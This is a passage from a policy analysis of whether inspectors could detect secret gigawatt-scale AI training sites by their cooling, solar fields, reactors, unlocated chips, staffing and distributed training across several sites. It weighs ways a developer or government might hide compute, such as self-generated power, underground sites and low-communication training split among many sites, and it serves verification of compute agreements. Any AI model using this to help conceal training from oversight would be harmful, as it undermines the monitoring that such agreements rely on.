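Hydrogen production is harder to rule out, since many planned hydrogen projects are also large and off-grid. Comparing a site's power supply with its cooling capacity should help tell the two apart. Computers drawing a constant gigawatt need coolers for about 1 GW of heat, while electrolyzers drawing the same power need them for about 0.25 GW. Even if an analyst misjudged both cooling capacities by a factor of 1.4, the estimates would be at least 0.7 GW for computers and no more than 0.35 GW for electrolyzers.

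That comparison doesn't help with bitcoin mines, which also turn nearly all their electricity into heat. US officials have identified 137 mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that single sites reach 500 MW. Miners often cool their machines with outside air instead of chillers, and they seldom install backup generators because they can stop at any time. Some mining companies are converting their sites to AI, so neither difference is permanent.

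Satellite images are also unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from one that stores files or runs websites, as Scher and Thiergart warn. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes software that looks for AI-oriented data centers in public information about their equipment and infrastructure. The researchers use it to decide which sites need more evidence. The software's score is not a calibrated probability that a site runs AI, nor does it estimate how much of the site's electricity AI uses.

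At a gigawatt the distinction matters less, because few other kinds of computing need so much power in one place. Proof would still have to come from inside the site, through an inspection, a staff member or records of the chips. Chiller makers could also help. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, and a supplier that delivered several hundred large chillers to one remote address would probably know what they were for.

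### How small a site can outsiders find?

In 2025, Joshua Clymer published software that identifies whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the sample, and the reliability of the result depends on that number. If the software found ten out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, while a hundred out of a hundred would lower that limit to 3%. They also don't report a false alarm rate. The United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so one false alarm per thousand buildings would leave an inspector with about 6,000 to check.

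Detection should get harder as a data center's power falls to around 10 MW, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

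At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A gigawatt site would have roughly eight to ten times that many.

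The 10,000 figure comes from Clymer's work alone, and Koopmanschap and Barten present it as evidence that detection is possible at that size, not as the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public researchers can. Koopmanschap and Barten also say active concealment has been studied too little, so their range for hidden sites is a judgment rather than a measured limit.

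Public methods are limited by news coverage as well as by the size of a site. Epoch AI's researchers consider sites below 100 MW a gap in their database mainly because such sites attract less news, not because the equipment is too small to see. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* covers a site in New York State that began as a bitcoin mine. Knowing where to look, the researchers could count 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building when the site had only 16 MW of IT power.

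Underground sites are a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart list several ways to detect tunneling, such as measuring vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten see ground sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since the sensors have to be close to the site. An underground data center still has to release its heat, and at a gigawatt its coolers or water pipes would be as large as those of a surface site.

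### The chips nobody has located

An inspectorate could count the world's AI chips and ask where each one is, instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At 1 to 1.3 kW each, a million H100s would use 1 to 1.3 GW, so the count alone does not rule out a secret gigawatt-scale run. The limit is also uncertain because nobody has yet done that tracing, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is.

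The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. Someone who wanted to use them for one large run would have to collect and install them, and would then need a gigawatt of cooling. So a chip count limits how much could be hidden, and a search for buildings and power plants can lower that limit.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding existing chips. Its 2026 scenario for a US-China agreement, Plan A, assumes that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most would be in data centers too large to hide easily, and the governments could trace many of the others through sales records.

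Even a small remainder could be a lot of computing by then. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the agreement. The median amount was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that would need nearly 1.3 GW of IT power, though newer chips would need less. These forecasts assume a hypothetical agreement and depend on how well both sides carry it out.

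### The same comparison at 100 MW and 10 MW

The table scales down a gigawatt site. The solar areas use the density of American plants with tracking panels in 2019. Building as compactly as the Abu Dhabi plant would take about a third less land. The spare reactor counts use the same reliability assumptions as the earlier gigawatt estimate. The counts of similar sites are rough, except for the published estimate for data centers above 10 MW.

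| | 1 GW | 100 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 770,000 to 1 million | 77,000 to 100,000 | 7,700 to 10,000 |
| Solar field | 90 km² | 9 km² | 0.9 km² |
| Battery containers of 5 MWh | 3,800 | 380 | 38 |
| Reactors of 5 MW | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| The same, with spares | 220 | 24 | 3 |
| Cooling-tower fans of 5.5 m | 67 | 7 | 1 |
| Solar plants of similar size or larger | a few dozen at most | hundreds | thousands |
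| Electricity users of similar size | a few AI sites, and some smelters | hundreds of data centers, mines and factories | 335 to 1,325 data centers, and many factories and campuses |

The range in the last cell comes from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The range is for all data centers above 10 MW and is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 MW, so there are more similar sites at smaller sizes.

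Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a site of any size can escape monitoring through utility records by generating its own power. They are right about the records, but solar power makes a small data center much easier to see. A 10 MW data hall can fit into 2,000 square meters, about a quarter of a soccer field, and might pass for an ordinary building if it drew power from the grid. To run on solar power, it would need a 52 MW solar field beside it, with panels covering at least 300 times as much land as the hall.

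Mapping software should find most solar fields of 0.9 square kilometers, because that is 90 times the area of the smallest site that Robinson and colleagues mapped. But thousands of solar farms are as large. An inspector could narrow them down by looking for fields with no power line to the grid and more batteries than usual, though the solar fields that supply some remote mines and towns would also fit that description.

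Two or three microreactors would be far harder to find in images. Three would take up less than a hectare, at 2,500 square meters each, and their coolers could be mistaken for those of a small factory. An inspector looking for a 10 MW reactor site would have to rely mostly on fuel and licensing records, which are weakest in the states that already have nuclear weapons.

### One training run on many sites

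A developer could also divide a gigawatt-scale training run among smaller sites, each of which would stand out less among its neighbors. Whether this works depends on how the sites exchange information. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. The sites then combine their results, update every copy and start the next step. If the exchange takes too long, the chips sit idle.

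Epoch AI worked out a 10 GW example in which 23 American sites, each beside a gas power plant, form a network 4,800 km long. Together, the sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each training step takes about five seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with links of 6 petabits per second, the whole data exchange between sites takes about 220 milliseconds. At worst, this adds less than 5% to the training time.

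Those links would be about 30 times faster than the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Most of that would pay for burying fiber along highways. An inspector could look for the digging, the permits and the thousands of optical switches at the ends of the links.

Companies already train AI models across more than one site. According to *Multicluster training*, OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft's network between data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

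Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduces a version that tolerates failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On standard tests, the model matched one trained in a single data center, and training used 236 times less bandwidth than exchanging results at every step.

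That test model was small, with 12 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, sending a full set of changes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link takes about 38 seconds. For a trillion-parameter model, it would take almost an hour, so the sites would need faster links, compressed updates or long periods of training independently.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that the developers doing it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. A government that already had the chips would not face that obstacle. Inspectors therefore should not assume that a training run split across sites would need a conspicuous new network, or that every site would run at the same time. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a site that loses power delays only its own contribution.

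Splitting the run across several sites makes each site smaller but does not reduce the total area of panels. Ten solar sites of 100 MW, or a hundred of 10 MW, would still cover about 90 square kilometers in total. Splitting would increase the number of reactors, because each site needs its own spares. One site would need 220 reactors, while ten sites would need 240 in total and a hundred would need 300.

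More people would also know about the project. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five employees. If each of a hundred sites had three such posts for guards and technicians, the sites would need about 1,500 employees, plus builders, fuel drivers and suppliers.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten, and would almost certainly find at least one of a hundred. If the chance for each small site were only 1%, they would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a hundred. Real chances are not fully independent, because the same weakness in a search could cause it to miss every site of the same design. But once inspectors have found one site, they can look for the same buildings elsewhere and trace its suppliers, staff and data links to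 the others.

Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single large campuses, because they are simpler to run and can adapt to training methods that need more communication. It expects companies to split a training run across sites mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place, and even then it expects most sites to range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. A legitimate run could therefore also use several sites, so a fiber link between two data centers is not in itself suspicious.
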